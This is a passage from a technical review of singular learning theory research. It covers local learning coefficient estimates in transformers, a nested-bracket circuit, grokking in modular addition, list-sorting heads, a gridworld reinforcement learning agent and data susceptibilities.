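Carroll and colleagues propose the trade-off in the free energy formula as the explanation, with training steps standing in for data. They expected a larger M to shrink the specialised solution's advantage in loss and to raise its coefficient, because that solution has more rules to store. They expected the coefficient of ridge regression to stay the same. This gives three cases.

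| Number of rules | Specialised solution compared with ridge regression | Expected course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower coefficient | Directly to the specialised solution |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher coefficient | Ridge regression first, then the specialised solution |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher coefficient | Ridge regression until the end of training |

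The team calculated the losses from the ideal predictors, and the gap does shrink as M grows. The coefficient depends on the architecture, so they could estimate it only in trained networks. For networks that ended up specialised, the estimate rose with M and crossed the level of ridge regression at about the value of M where the detour through ridge regression began. This is the best evidence for the explanation, since the crossing could have come at a very different value. Three smaller architectures behaved similarly.

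Above 32 rules, however, the estimated coefficient of the specialised networks stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly implement the specialised strategy. If the estimates are right, the increase in delay from 32 to 128 rules must come from the shrinking loss gap alone. For high M, no network reached the specialised solution, so there was no coefficient to compare.

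The sampling is another weak point. The walks had not fully settled in the final networks with few rules, which usually makes the estimates too low. The explanation requires a low coefficient in these same networks, so the rise with M may be less steep than it looks.

The coefficient for ridge regression at the end of training may also differ from its value when the network switched away from that strategy. Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficients after 150,000 steps, but the switch began within the first 15,000. The coefficient fell in all the networks between those points, possibly through the same kind of collapse as in the smaller regression model. Estimates made during training give the explanation mixed support. For some of the lower intermediate values of M, the coefficient spiked around the turning point, as the explanation predicts. For higher ones, the spike was weak or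 missing, though the general fall may have hidden it.

A difference in learning speed could produce the same sequence. In 2024, Nguyen and Reddy proposed that, in a related classification task, a network acquires in-context learning faster than it memorises. This could also explain why networks with very few rules skip ridge regression, if a few rules are quick to memorise. Separating the two explanations would require solutions that have different local learning coefficients but take equally long to learn.

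The trade-off also predicts that, for every finite M, networks should eventually stop using ridge regression, but those trained on 362 rules or more never did. They may have lacked the capacity to store so many rules accurately, which would fit with the slightly lower threshold in smaller networks. More training might help, since the networks trained on 182 and 256 rules were still improving very slowly at the end. But near the threshold the turning point came at around step 30,000, which left plenty of time for a switch.

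Carroll and colleagues also consider that the networks may lose the ability to change. Around the threshold, the turn away from ridge regression would come during the general fall in the coefficient. If weights are collapsing by then, the network may no longer be able to build the specialised solution, even though it would lower the loss. Preventing the collapse would test this directly, because networks trained on somewhat more than 256 rules should then begin to specialise if the explanation is right.

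## Measuring single attention heads and finding an unknown circuit

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues returned to the two-layer language model and estimated the coefficient for one attention head at a time. They also estimated it on data other than the training data, such as program code. These two refinements helped them find a group of cooperating heads that nobody had described before.

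### Freezing the rest of the network

Call the weights of the chosen head v and all the other weights u. At a checkpoint (u*, v*), u stays fixed and only v varies. Let L′ be the loss on the chosen data, and let V(ε) be the volume of settings v near v* for which L′(u*, v) differs from L′(u*, v*) by less than ε. The refined coefficient is

λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε goes to zero.

This is the exponent of the volume law again, since halving a small ε divides the volume by 2^λ. The estimator also keeps its form:

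λ̂ = nβ · (E[L′ₙ(u*, v)] − L′ₙ(u*, v*)),

where the average E runs over samples of v with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·L′ₙ(u*, v) − (γ/2)·‖v − v*‖²). In practice, the random walk draws its batches from the chosen data and leaves out the part of each step that would change other weights. Wang and colleagues ran four walks of 200 steps per estimate, with nβ = 30 and γ = 200.

On the training data, the theory still applies to a single head when all other weights are frozen. The head is then a smaller statistical model, and if the whole network is at a local minimum, so is the head. But the head's coefficient is not its share of the network's coefficient. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² is zero along a curve through a = b = 1, and its coefficient there is 1/2 when both weights are free. With either weight frozen at 1, the other also has a coefficient of 1/2, so the separate coefficients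 add up to 1. Freezing removes the directions in which two components can compensate for each other and leave the loss unchanged. The free energy formula would also apply only to a learner that trains one head inside an otherwise finished network.

Changing the data causes more problems, because a checkpoint may not be near a minimum of the loss on the new data. By Cai's calculation for a tilted plane, a gradient of length 1 lowers the estimate by 4.5 at these settings. Some estimates on code appear to fall below zero in one of the team's additional training runs.

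The estimates also describe the loss landscape at a very coarse scale. A typical estimate for these heads, 30, means that the samples' loss averages 1 nat above the checkpoint's. Replacing a second-layer head's output with its average value raises the loss by at most about a quarter of a nat. The walks therefore reach settings where the head raises the loss more than this replacement would. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the absolute values are accurate, but they have some confidence that the estimates rank the heads correctly.

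### Sixteen curves

The team labels each head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. They first determined what each head does at the end of training, without using the coefficient. From attention scores, they identified two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) and a current-token head (0:5), which attends almost entirely to the token at its own position.

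To classify the other eleven, they replaced each head's output with its average (mean ablation) and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. Most of these involved multigrams, common sequences of tokens that may have gaps. Some heads specialised. For head 1:5, 98% of the affected predictions were closing brackets or quotation marks. Head 1:3 handles pairs such as "neither ... nor", and head 1:0 handles numbers and prices.

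The heads' coefficient curves start out similar and diverge during training. The team grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that sorts curves into a chosen number of clusters by their distance from each cluster's average. With two clusters in the second layer, it separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With three in the first layer, it separated the current-token head, the two previous-token heads and the five multigram heads. A random split into groups of the same sizes would have a 1 in 28 chance of being correct in the second layer and a 1 in 168 chance in the first.

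Those odds make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the team chose the number of clusters by eye. Of the four clustering algorithms they tried, two divided the first layer differently when set to produce three clusters, and one put the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5 together with the induction heads. Still, the finer divisions also made sense. With four clusters in the second layer, the main algorithm put 1:3 and 1:5 in a cluster of their own.

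Among the multigram heads, those with more memorised sequences had higher final coefficients, with an R² of 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second. This fits the interpretation of the coefficient as an amount of information, but the two correlations were calculated from only five and six heads, respectively.

### Other seeds and other settings

Wang and colleagues trained three more networks and sorted the heads in each using clusters fitted to the original network. The table gives the results for two clusters per layer.

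| Run | Induction heads | Separated from the rest of the second layer? | Current-token head; previous-token heads | Separated from the rest of the first layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1:6, 1:7 | Yes | 0:5; 0:1, 0:4 | Yes |
| Second | 1:0 | Yes | 0:6; 0:1 | Yes |
| Third | 1:6 | Yes | 0:2; 0:4 | No |
| Fourth | 1:1, 1:3 | Yes | 0:6; 0:0, 0:3 | Yes |

The result for the induction heads is the best evidence that the curves carry information about function, because the clusters were tested on networks that weren't used to fit them, and the number of induction heads varied. *Patterning* (2026) reports similar variation, with one and sometimes two induction heads in ordinarily trained models. The results for the first layer are less reliable. With three clusters, only the fourth new run was entirely correct.

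The runs with different seeds also suggest an explanation for the fall in the whole network's coefficient during LM3, between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Some of these runs had no such fall, although Hoogland and colleagues had found one in all five of theirs. In every run, however, the coefficients of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2. These heads are therefore a likely source of the network's fall, but their decline may be too small to show in the total when other heads are becoming more complex.

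The sampler settings could also explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues had raised nβ slightly, to 30. When they estimated the whole network's coefficient on other texts, from children's stories to scientific abstracts, the curves kept their general shape, but the fall in LM3 flattened on some texts and came slightly earlier on others. They think the new settings are a more likely cause of these changes than the texts.

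The choice of sampler also affects estimates for single heads. Hitchcock and Hoogland followed one head of a four-layer transformer through training and repeated the estimates with step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. The curves agreed over a wide range of step sizes with RMSProp preconditioning, but not with plain Langevin dynamics, which can return plausible but wrong values without warning. Wang and colleagues used plain Langevin dynamics with a step size of 0.001. Their groups of heads transferred to new seeds, which suggests that the sampler's errors did not hide the differences between heads, but it would be worth repeating the measurements with RMSProp preconditioning.

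Methods that need less compute give some of the same results. In a resampling ablation, researchers replace a head's output with its output on a different text. Ranking the heads by the resulting damage at the end of training gives almost the same order as ranking them by the coefficient. Ablation also showed that head 0:0 behaves unusually for much of training, when it attends to spaces, whereas the coefficient distinguished head 1:6 more clearly. The trace of the Hessian, restricted to single heads, separated some of the head types but gave noisier curves.

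### An induction head that prefers code

Code repeats variable names and fixed syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher coefficients on code than on the Pile, and heads that store multigrams of ordinary prose to have lower ones. Both predictions held. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had ended up with nearly identical coefficients on the Pile, but on code the coefficient of 1:6 was clearly higher.

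The team then looked at which predictions worsened most when they ablated each head. The predictions for head 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters, as expected of a head partly specialised in code. This check relies on reading selected examples, so it supports the difference but doesn't measure its size.

On code, the coefficient of head 1:7 peaks several thousand steps before that of head 1:6. To find out when each head starts to work, the team ablated the other and measured in-context learning. Each head's contribution appeared at about the time its coefficient peaked. This links a feature of the curve to an event in a particular head, which is a more specific match than one with a stage of the whole network. The coefficient for both heads together peaked on code when the intact network's in-context learning stopped improving.

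### The multigram circuit

A transformer with one attention layer can predict simple multigrams, including three-token sequences with a gap. More complex multigrams may require heads in different layers to work together. The two-layer network behaves much like a one-layer network until around LM3, so Wang and colleagues expected any such cooperation to begin about then. They also suspected this cooperation would displace simpler multigrams the heads had already stored.

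To look for this displacement, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data. At each position in a text, the loss was now

Σ M(t) · log[M(t) / f(t)],

where M(t) and f(t) are the probabilities that the one-layer and the two-layer model give to the token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A high coefficient under this loss means that changes to a head disturb predictions that a one-layer model could also make.

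Until LM3, the new coefficients resembled those on ordinary text. After that, they fell relative to the ordinary-text coefficients in every head, most of all in the previous-token, current-token and induction heads and the first-layer multigram heads. The drop was easy to explain in the first three types, which had helped to predict simple multigrams early on and then taken up other roles. It was surprising in the first-layer multigram heads, because ablation indicated that they predicted multigrams throughout training. In the second-layer multigram heads, the coefficient rose during LM3 and later fell much less.

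The coefficient thus identified a set of candidate heads and the approximate time in training when a circuit might have formed. It gave no evidence that these heads exchange information, and the fall in the estimates could have another cause. From LM3 on, the two-layer network moves away from the one-layer model, so it is no longer near a minimum of the loss that compares them. A growing slope in that loss would lower the estimates by itself. The case for a circuit therefore depends on three other kinds of evidence, none of which uses the coefficient.

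The first came from ablating the same heads at step 8,500 and at the end of training. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end, these words were no longer among the predictions most affected by ablating it, and ablation mainly hurt the prediction of closing brackets, the speciality of head 1:5 in the layer above. Other multigrams moved up a layer. Head 0:0 at first predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". Later, head 1:0 did this, and head 0:0 handled only words that end in those letters, such as "Santiago".

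The second was path patching, which isolates the influence of some heads on another. The team ablated the first-layer multigram heads and recorded what head 1:5 then produced. They inserted this output into an otherwise normal run, so that any damage had to pass through 1:5. Patching increased the loss on artificial sentences with a quotation inside parentheses, where the network must close both in the right order. This dependence appeared at about the predicted time. With simple parentheses, patching did some damage during LM4 but little by the end of training. Head 1:5 can therefore close a single bracket more or less on its own, but it relies on the first layer for nested ones.

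The third was composition between heads, calculated from the weights alone. The score is ‖QW‖ / (‖Q‖·‖W‖), where W is the matrix through which a first-layer head writes to the residual stream, Q is the matrix that determines where a second-layer head attends, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Scores between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and began to rise in LM4. Scores between first-layer multigram heads and induction heads began to fall in LM4. Each first-layer multigram head's scores with the six second-layer multigram heads also moved closely together.

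Wang and colleagues conclude that the multigram heads of both layers memorise simple sequences independently until about the end of LM3. The first-layer heads then forget some of these sequences and begin supporting the second layer, which specialises in more complex ones. The team calls this arrangement the multigram circuit. As far as they know, nobody had previously found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language.

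The evidence is strongest for head 1:5 and nested brackets, where the team intervened in the computation. For the other second-layer multigram heads, the evidence is mainly composition scores and migrating sequences, which show that the heads could cooperate but not that they do. The path patching ablated all the first-layer multigram heads at once, so the individual contribution of head 0:7 is still unknown, as is what information passes between the layers. The detailed tests come from the original run, while the comparison of seeds covers the coefficient curves.

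Other methods could probably have led to the circuit. Ablation at the end of training shows that 0:7 and 1:5 affect the same brackets, and plotting composition scores for all 64 pairs of heads would have shown the multigram heads' scores changing together. The team also had a hypothesis about cooperation, with an approximate date, before they made the measurement that singled out the first-layer heads. The coefficient gave them a reason to re-examine heads whose role seemed settled and to compare two particular moments in training.

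### Larger models and later work

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on the 70-million-weight Pythia model. They used the relative difference between each head's coefficients on code and on the Pile to identify the model's only previous-token head and a cluster of induction heads. Attention scores confirmed all but one of these classifications. The researchers did not look for a multigram circuit in this model.

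*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three researchers with the earlier work, studied the same small network using susceptibilities. These measure how a head responds to small changes in the data, and they build on the same quantity as the refined coefficients. In four seeds, the second-strongest pattern in the responses separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest, although it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the original run. The circuit included the current-token head 0:5, whose role had puzzled the earlier team, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also includes it. In the original run, the third pattern grouped the bracket heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, but less cleanly, because two other heads shared it. This is some further evidence for grouping the bracket heads, but not an independent replication, because the network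 and the type of sampler were the same.

The main obstacle to using these methods on larger models is that every head needs its own random walks. Baker and colleagues paid about $5,000 to calculate susceptibilities for all 384 heads of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights at one checkpoint. At that price, a curve with 50 checkpoints would cost about $250,000. Refined coefficients require fewer evaluations of the loss and should be cheaper, but their cost also grows with the number of heads and checkpoints. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing only some of the heads, which would save money but make it easier to miss an unexpected circuit.

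## Small tasks with known solutions: modular arithmetic, list sorting and a gridworld

An attention head in a language model can serve several functions at once, so a rise or fall in its coefficient has more than one possible explanation. Small artificial tasks have fewer solutions, and for some of them researchers can describe the competing solutions in advance and check whether the estimated coefficient changes as expected when a network switches from one to another.

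In modular addition, a standard example, the network receives two whole numbers below a prime p and has to output the remainder after dividing their sum by p. With p = 53, 40 and 20 give 7. Networks trained on part of the addition table often "grok", meaning that they memorise the training pairs early, do badly on all other pairs for a long time, and then abruptly improve on them with further training. Researchers had already reverse-engineered an algorithm that such networks learn, which adds the numbers as angles using trigonometric identities, so they can recognise a generalising solution without the coefficient.

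### Rules are cheaper than tables

In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, written at a weekend hackathon, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise. In networks that had learned addition, the estimated coefficient grew in proportion to the modulus p, with a slope close to 8. Networks trained on a random table instead of the addition table could only memorise, and their estimated coefficient grew roughly with p². Up to p = 25, it nearly equalled the number of training examples, 0.8·p², apart from a constant offset. Ignoring that offset, the estimates at p = 25 are about 500 for memorising and 200 for generalising.

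This is a clear separation in the expected direction, since a network has to store every entry of a random table but can cover a regular table with one rule. But the memorising networks had learned a different task, so the experiment did not compare two solutions to the same task. The absolute values also matched theory less well than the growth rates did. The theoretical value for the simplest generalising solution was 4p, half of what Panickssery and Vaintrob measured. They suggest this is because their networks always ran at least two copies of the algorithm. However, the exact number of copies made little difference. At p = 53, networks with four to seven copies had estimates within about 10% of each other.

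Lakkapragada trained 500 networks at p = 53 and measured the coefficient before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked. As with the toy autoencoder, the aim was to predict the waiting time from the change in free energy, ΔF. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the waiting time against ΔF sloped downwards but explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada counts the slope as support for the hypothesis. However, in the paper's formula the waiting time grows with exp(β·ΔF), which would give an upward slope.

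Lakkapragada also found that, on a regression task with sine waves, a wide network that memorised had a lower estimated coefficient than a linear model that generalised. A low estimate can therefore come from either a simple solution or an architecture with many redundant weights.

The other result comes from fitting polynomials with up to about a thousand weights to 500 points. A polynomial is a regular model, so the coefficient should be about half the number of weights, but the estimates were lower. This is probably because many weights could vary freely during sampling. High powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so the loss hardly depends on the weights that multiply them, and above degree 500 there are more weights than data points. Lakkapragada attributes the low estimates to different polynomials agreeing on the limited range of inputs, but that can't be right, because two polynomials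 that agree on a whole interval are identical.

### The coefficient during grokking

Panickssery and Vaintrob also tracked the estimate through training. They allowed the random walk to move only at right angles to the gradient, to keep it from sliding downhill at checkpoints that are not minima. The estimate's curve resembled that of the loss on unseen pairs, although they calculated the estimate from the training pairs alone. A reader of the post objected that the curve did not show where generalisation began. The estimate started to rise more steeply at about that point, but the training loss was still falling and could explain the rise. Their networks generalised early in training, which makes it hard to separate generalisation from the fall in training loss.

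In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the input pairs for arithmetic modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated local learning coefficient peaked before the network generalised, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose, and kept falling for some time after that accuracy levelled off. Runs with other primes, widths and training settings gave similar curves.

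The peak might therefore serve as an early sign of generalisation. However, the main evidence is an average over 100 runs, which shows the typical order of events but not whether a peak in a single run predicts when that run will generalise. The trace of the Hessian could have served the same purpose, since it peaked and fell together with the coefficient. They diverged only after grokking, when the trace rose again while the coefficient kept falling. Cullen and colleagues think that weight decay was still simplifying the network at that point, while the directions that still mattered became steeper.

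The memorising and generalising solutions both have almost no training loss, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower coefficient. The formula doesn't explain why the network memorises first. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the theory only to determine which solution is preferable, and attribute the delay in generalising to the path gradient descent takes.

### Formulas that give the opposite order

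Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the coefficients of both solutions. Their network squares the input to each hidden unit, which makes exact results possible. For the memorising solution, they assume that the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights adapt. With K hidden units, the coefficient is then at most

½ · p · K,

which is 27,136 for this network. For the generalising solution, they get

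½ · K · (3p − 1),

or 80,896. By these formulas the coefficient should roughly triple, at least, when the network groks. In the experiment it fell.

The second formula gives a higher value mainly because it lets all the network's weights vary, while the first varies only the output weights. There are 54,272 output weights, and half of that is 27,136. The whole network has 162,816 weights. Each hidden unit's input and output weights can be rescaled against each other, so one is subtracted per hidden unit, and half of the remainder is 80,896. Both formulas therefore assume hardly any degeneracy among the weights they allow to vary.

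Cullen and colleagues call the second formula a generic reference value and point out that a trained network may effectively use fewer hidden units. The coefficient of the generalising solution would fall below 27,136 only if the network effectively used at most 343 of its 1,024 hidden units. The training data also limit the coefficient, which the formula doesn't take into account. About 1,124 training pairs with 53 outputs each impose some 59,600 conditions on the weights, so at a typical solution with zero training loss the coefficient can't be much higher than half that number, or 29,800, whether the network has memorised the pairs or learned the rule.

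The formula for the generalising solution is more accurate about scaling. It predicts that the final coefficient grows linearly with both p and the width K, as the estimates did. Panickssery and Vaintrob had also found linear growth with p, but only slight growth with network size. The two studies used different architectures and sampler settings, and nobody has reconciled their results. Comparing absolute values would not help, because Cullen and colleagues obtained estimates for the same trained network that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the sampler's step size and the strength of its pull towards the checkpoint.

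### Two heads that divide up the numbers

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a transformer with one attention layer and two heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Two tables for each head, calculated directly from the weights, show how the transformer works. One gives how strongly each number attends to every other number, and the other gives the effect of an attended number on the output. In a trained network, the current number attends most to the next larger number in the list, and the head copies that number to the output.

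The network learned to sort within roughly the first hundred steps, while the estimated coefficient rose steeply. Loss and coefficient then stayed fairly constant, with both heads copying overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the numbers between them, each copying only certain blocks of neighbouring numbers, which Urdshals and Urdshals call vocabulary-splitting. The coefficient and the loss both fell as this division developed. The division and the fall in the coefficient also occurred without weight decay, so the simplification did not depend on an explicit penalty on large weights.

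In a variant without layer normalisation, the coefficient matched the mechanism better than a cruder measure of complexity, the combined rank of the tables. The combined rank dropped while the network was still only 20% accurate. The coefficient began to fall later, when the heads divided the numbers between them.

The outcome depends on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. When the gaps averaged 4.7, the network kept using vocabulary-splitting. When they averaged 2.2 and varied less, one head's blocks gradually shrank, and the coefficient kept falling to a minimum. That head then began to lower the scores of the numbers it attended to, while the other head copied the whole range. Researchers had earlier found this behaviour, called copy-suppression, in GPT-2. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly, so the head seems to increase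 the network's confidence in correct answers.

Copy-suppression also ended with a considerably lower estimate than vocabulary-splitting, although the two estimates come from different data and slightly different sampler settings. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the vocabulary-splitting network further on lists with small gaps, it switched to copy-suppression. Training the copy-suppressing network on the original lists did not reverse the change. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that a more degenerate region is harder to leave, which agrees with the waiting times that Wang and Zhu derived for an idealised process. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve the coefficient, which is that a head's blocks can shrink away gradually, but no equally smooth path leads back.

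Two of the control experiments weaken the evidence linking the coefficient to the heads. A network with a single head can't divide the numbers between heads, yet its coefficient also fell slightly, so part of the fall in the two-head network may have another cause. In a network with three heads, the third head switched to copy-suppression at around step 5,900. The coefficient did not reflect this change, which appeared only in the tables and in a lower loss on lists with small gaps.

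The stages are less independent of the mechanism than those in the language model, because Urdshals and Urdshals placed the boundaries by combining changes in the curves with patterns they saw in the tables. If they had used only the turning points of the curves, as Hoogland and colleagues did, the stage with overlapping heads would not have appeared. Across the three seeds they tested for the two-head network, the number of blocks differed by at most one, and the other results stayed the same.

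### From loss to regret

The networks in these tasks learn from correct answers, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns from the rewards it receives for acting in an environment. Training makes rewarded actions more likely. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the total reward from an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less, and its regret is how far its average return falls below the best achievable average. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to this setting by replacing loss with regret.

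Ordinary Bayesian learning needs a probability for the data, but a reward is not a probability. Elliott and colleagues use an established link between control and inference, in which the probability of an outcome decreases exponentially with its cost. The data are also a problem, because an agent's episodes depend on the policy it followed when it collected them. To judge a policy w by episodes that other policies produced, they reweight each episode and estimate the regret as

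Gₙ(w) = (1/n) · Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ).

Here τᵢ is the i-th episode, wᵢ is the policy that produced it, and g(τᵢ) is how far its return fell short of the best expected return from the same starting point. The fraction is the episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy, wᵢ. Factors that depend only on the environment cancel out, leaving the probabilities of the actions. If an episode has two moves, each with probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.8 under the new one, its weight is 0.64/0.25 = 2.56.

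Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy formula keeps its form when Gₙ replaces the average loss, with the coefficient defined by excess regret instead of excess loss.

The theorem assumes that no episode can do better than the best expected return from its starting point. This holds if every action has a deterministic outcome and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes are random, because a lucky episode can exceed that expected return. For policies that are only locally optimal, the theorem also needs a condition similar to relatively finite variance, which has to be checked in each case. The intermediate policies that interest Elliott and colleagues are only locally optimal, so the theorem justifies applying the formula to them only if this condition holds.

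They predict from the formula that training will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Regret should stay level for a while and then drop suddenly, and the coefficient should rise at each drop. The prediction orders the policies by complexity but doesn't specify which ones will appear, what their coefficients will be or when the switches will happen.

These predictions follow from the theorem, and the paper states them before it reports the experiments. But it mentions no preregistration, so the team may have seen some curves before settling on the predictions. Chen and colleagues had also already observed the coefficient rising at such transitions in the toy autoencoder in 2023. The experiment is therefore best seen as a test of whether an expectation from supervised learning carries over to reinforcement learning.

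### A mouse, a cheese and a corner

The environment is an 11 by 11 grid containing a mouse and a piece of cheese. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. In the main experiment, each step after the first multiplies the reward by 0.98, so cheese ten steps away is worth 0.83. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. There are only 14,520 possible situations, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly and compare the whole policy with a list of known ones.

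They trained 25 networks with different seeds and assigned a checkpoint to a policy if its action probabilities were close enough to that policy's. They did not use the estimated coefficient to make this assignment.

| Policy | Behaviour | Mean estimated coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Second | To the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
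| Third | Straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The regret dropped and the coefficient jumped at each change of policy, as predicted. All three policies appeared in 23 of the 25 runs. Elliott and colleagues checked for simpler explanations of the jumps. The overall size of the weights grew steadily, so it does not explain them. If the coefficient were just a linear function of the regret, the three policies' average regrets and coefficients would lie on a straight line, but a statistical test over the 23 runs ruled that out (p = 0.0001).

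The researchers also estimated the coefficient using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, for which the second and third policies are both perfect. The regret on these episodes is zero before and after the switch between these policies, but the estimate often spiked or changed slope at the switch. The coefficient can therefore help detect a change that the regret doesn't show, although these estimates were much noisier.

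The values describe the landscape at a coarse scale, as in the language models. The team used nβ = 1,000, so an estimate of 328.7 means that the sampled policies had on average 0.33 more regret than the checkpoint. An episode can return at most 1, so these policies were much worse than the one the walks were meant to measure.

The coefficient gradually fell during the third policy in every run, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think the network was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

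The timing of the switches followed a regular pattern, which the team estimated from further experiments instead of deriving it from the theory. They ran 14 or 15 seeds for each setting and fitted a formula to the step at which the second policy appeared. Raising the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.98, which reduces the penalty for delay, postponed the switch by about 250 steps. This fits the theory, since the agent then loses less by wandering and so gains less by switching. The team also expected that placing the cheese randomly in more episodes would increase the incentive to leave the first policy, but in the fitted formula, each additional 10 percentage points of such episodes delays the switch by about 69 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and randomly placed cheese in at least 60% of the episodes, the agents skipped the second policy.

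### Why the signs differ

The coefficient moved in different directions in the three tasks.

| Task | Change in the network | Estimated coefficient | Timing | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | From memorising to generalising | Falls | Peaks before generalisation and still falls after test accuracy levels off | 100 |
| List sorting | From overlapping heads to divided numbers | Falls | Falls while the heads divide the numbers | 3 |
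| Gridworld | To a policy with less regret | Rises | Jumps as the regret drops | 25 |

The free energy formula is compatible with both a rising and a falling coefficient. In the gridworld, each new policy has lower regret, which can outweigh a higher coefficient. In modular addition, the training loss is close to zero before and after grokking, so the later solution is preferable only if its coefficient is lower. List sorting is harder to explain with the formula because the loss and the coefficient fall together, as they did in stage LM3 of the language model.

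The gridworld gives the best evidence that the coefficient rises as a network moves to a better solution, since the policies were identified independently and the result holds across many seeds. Falls in the coefficient are harder to interpret, because they occurred when networks generalised and when attention heads divided their work, but also in a sorting network with only one head and in agents whose policy had stopped changing. To tell these cases apart, researchers needed the accuracy on unseen pairs, the attention tables or the policy itself.

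## Changing the data to speed up, delay or select a structure

Most of the experiments so far compared the coefficient with another sign of change in the same training run. To find out whether one depends on the other, researchers have to change something and observe the effect, and the training data are the easiest thing to change. Susceptibilities, the responses of network components to small changes in the data, let researchers estimate which changes will matter before retraining.

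### A response calculated from fluctuations

Mixing a small share h of new data into the training distribution changes the loss from L to L + h·ΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L and L′ is the loss on the new data. An observable φ is any number that depends on the weights, and ⟨φ⟩ is its average over the localised posterior, the distribution that the random walk samples around a checkpoint. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility χ as the rate at which ⟨φ⟩ changes with h, divided by nβ.

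Adding the new data multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by exp(−nβh·ΔL), which is about 1 − nβh·ΔL when h is small. The new average is therefore

(⟨φ⟩ − nβh·⟨φ·ΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh·⟨ΔL⟩) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh·(⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩·⟨ΔL⟩).

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. Dividing the change by nβh gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The covariance refers only to the original posterior, so samples around the existing checkpoint are enough to estimate it.

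For example, suppose a walk returns four settings, with φ equal to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and ΔL equal to −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The average of φ·ΔL is 0.0325 and the product of the two averages is 0.0125, so χ = 0.0125 − 0.0325 = −0.02. With nβ = 30, mixing in 1% of the new data should change ⟨φ⟩ by 30 × 0.01 × (−0.02) = −0.006, from 0.25 to 0.244. An exact reweighting of the four samples also gives 0.244 to three decimal places.

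The identity comes from statistical physics and does not depend on singular learning theory. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A wall with a single gap divides the grid in two. At intermediate temperatures, a spin in the left half covaries more than 25 times as strongly with the left half as with the right, so the covariances reveal the wall. Near the temperature at which the whole grid begins to align, the ratio falls towards 1 and they no longer reveal it. The temperature of the random walk could likewise affect which structures susceptibilities reveal in a neural network.

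For an attention head, Baker and colleagues use the observable on which the refined coefficient is based, the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. They therefore describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of that coefficient. The two can differ, however, because the observable remains the loss on the original data. Suppose a head has a single weight w, with loss w² on the original data and 2w² on the new data. Mixing in the new data makes the loss steeper, which keeps the samples closer to the minimum. Their average loss on the original data falls, so the susceptibility is negative. But the coefficient is 1/2 for any mixture of the two, since steepness does not affect it.

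### Known circuits, a new structure and 510 clusters

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer language model, using a single token in its context as the new data. Each token then has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. When a susceptibility is negative, weight changes that make the head worse overall also tend to make the token less likely, as one would expect if the head helps to predict it. The team calls this "expression" and the opposite "suppression".

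The heads mostly respond alike. The strongest pattern in their responses, which accounts for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, mainly separates word beginnings and spaces from word endings. The induction circuit appears only in the much weaker second pattern. *Patterning*, by George Wang and Daniel Murfet, reports that the unstandardised susceptibilities to induction patterns are positive in every head, so the induction heads differ from the others in the size of their response, not its sign.

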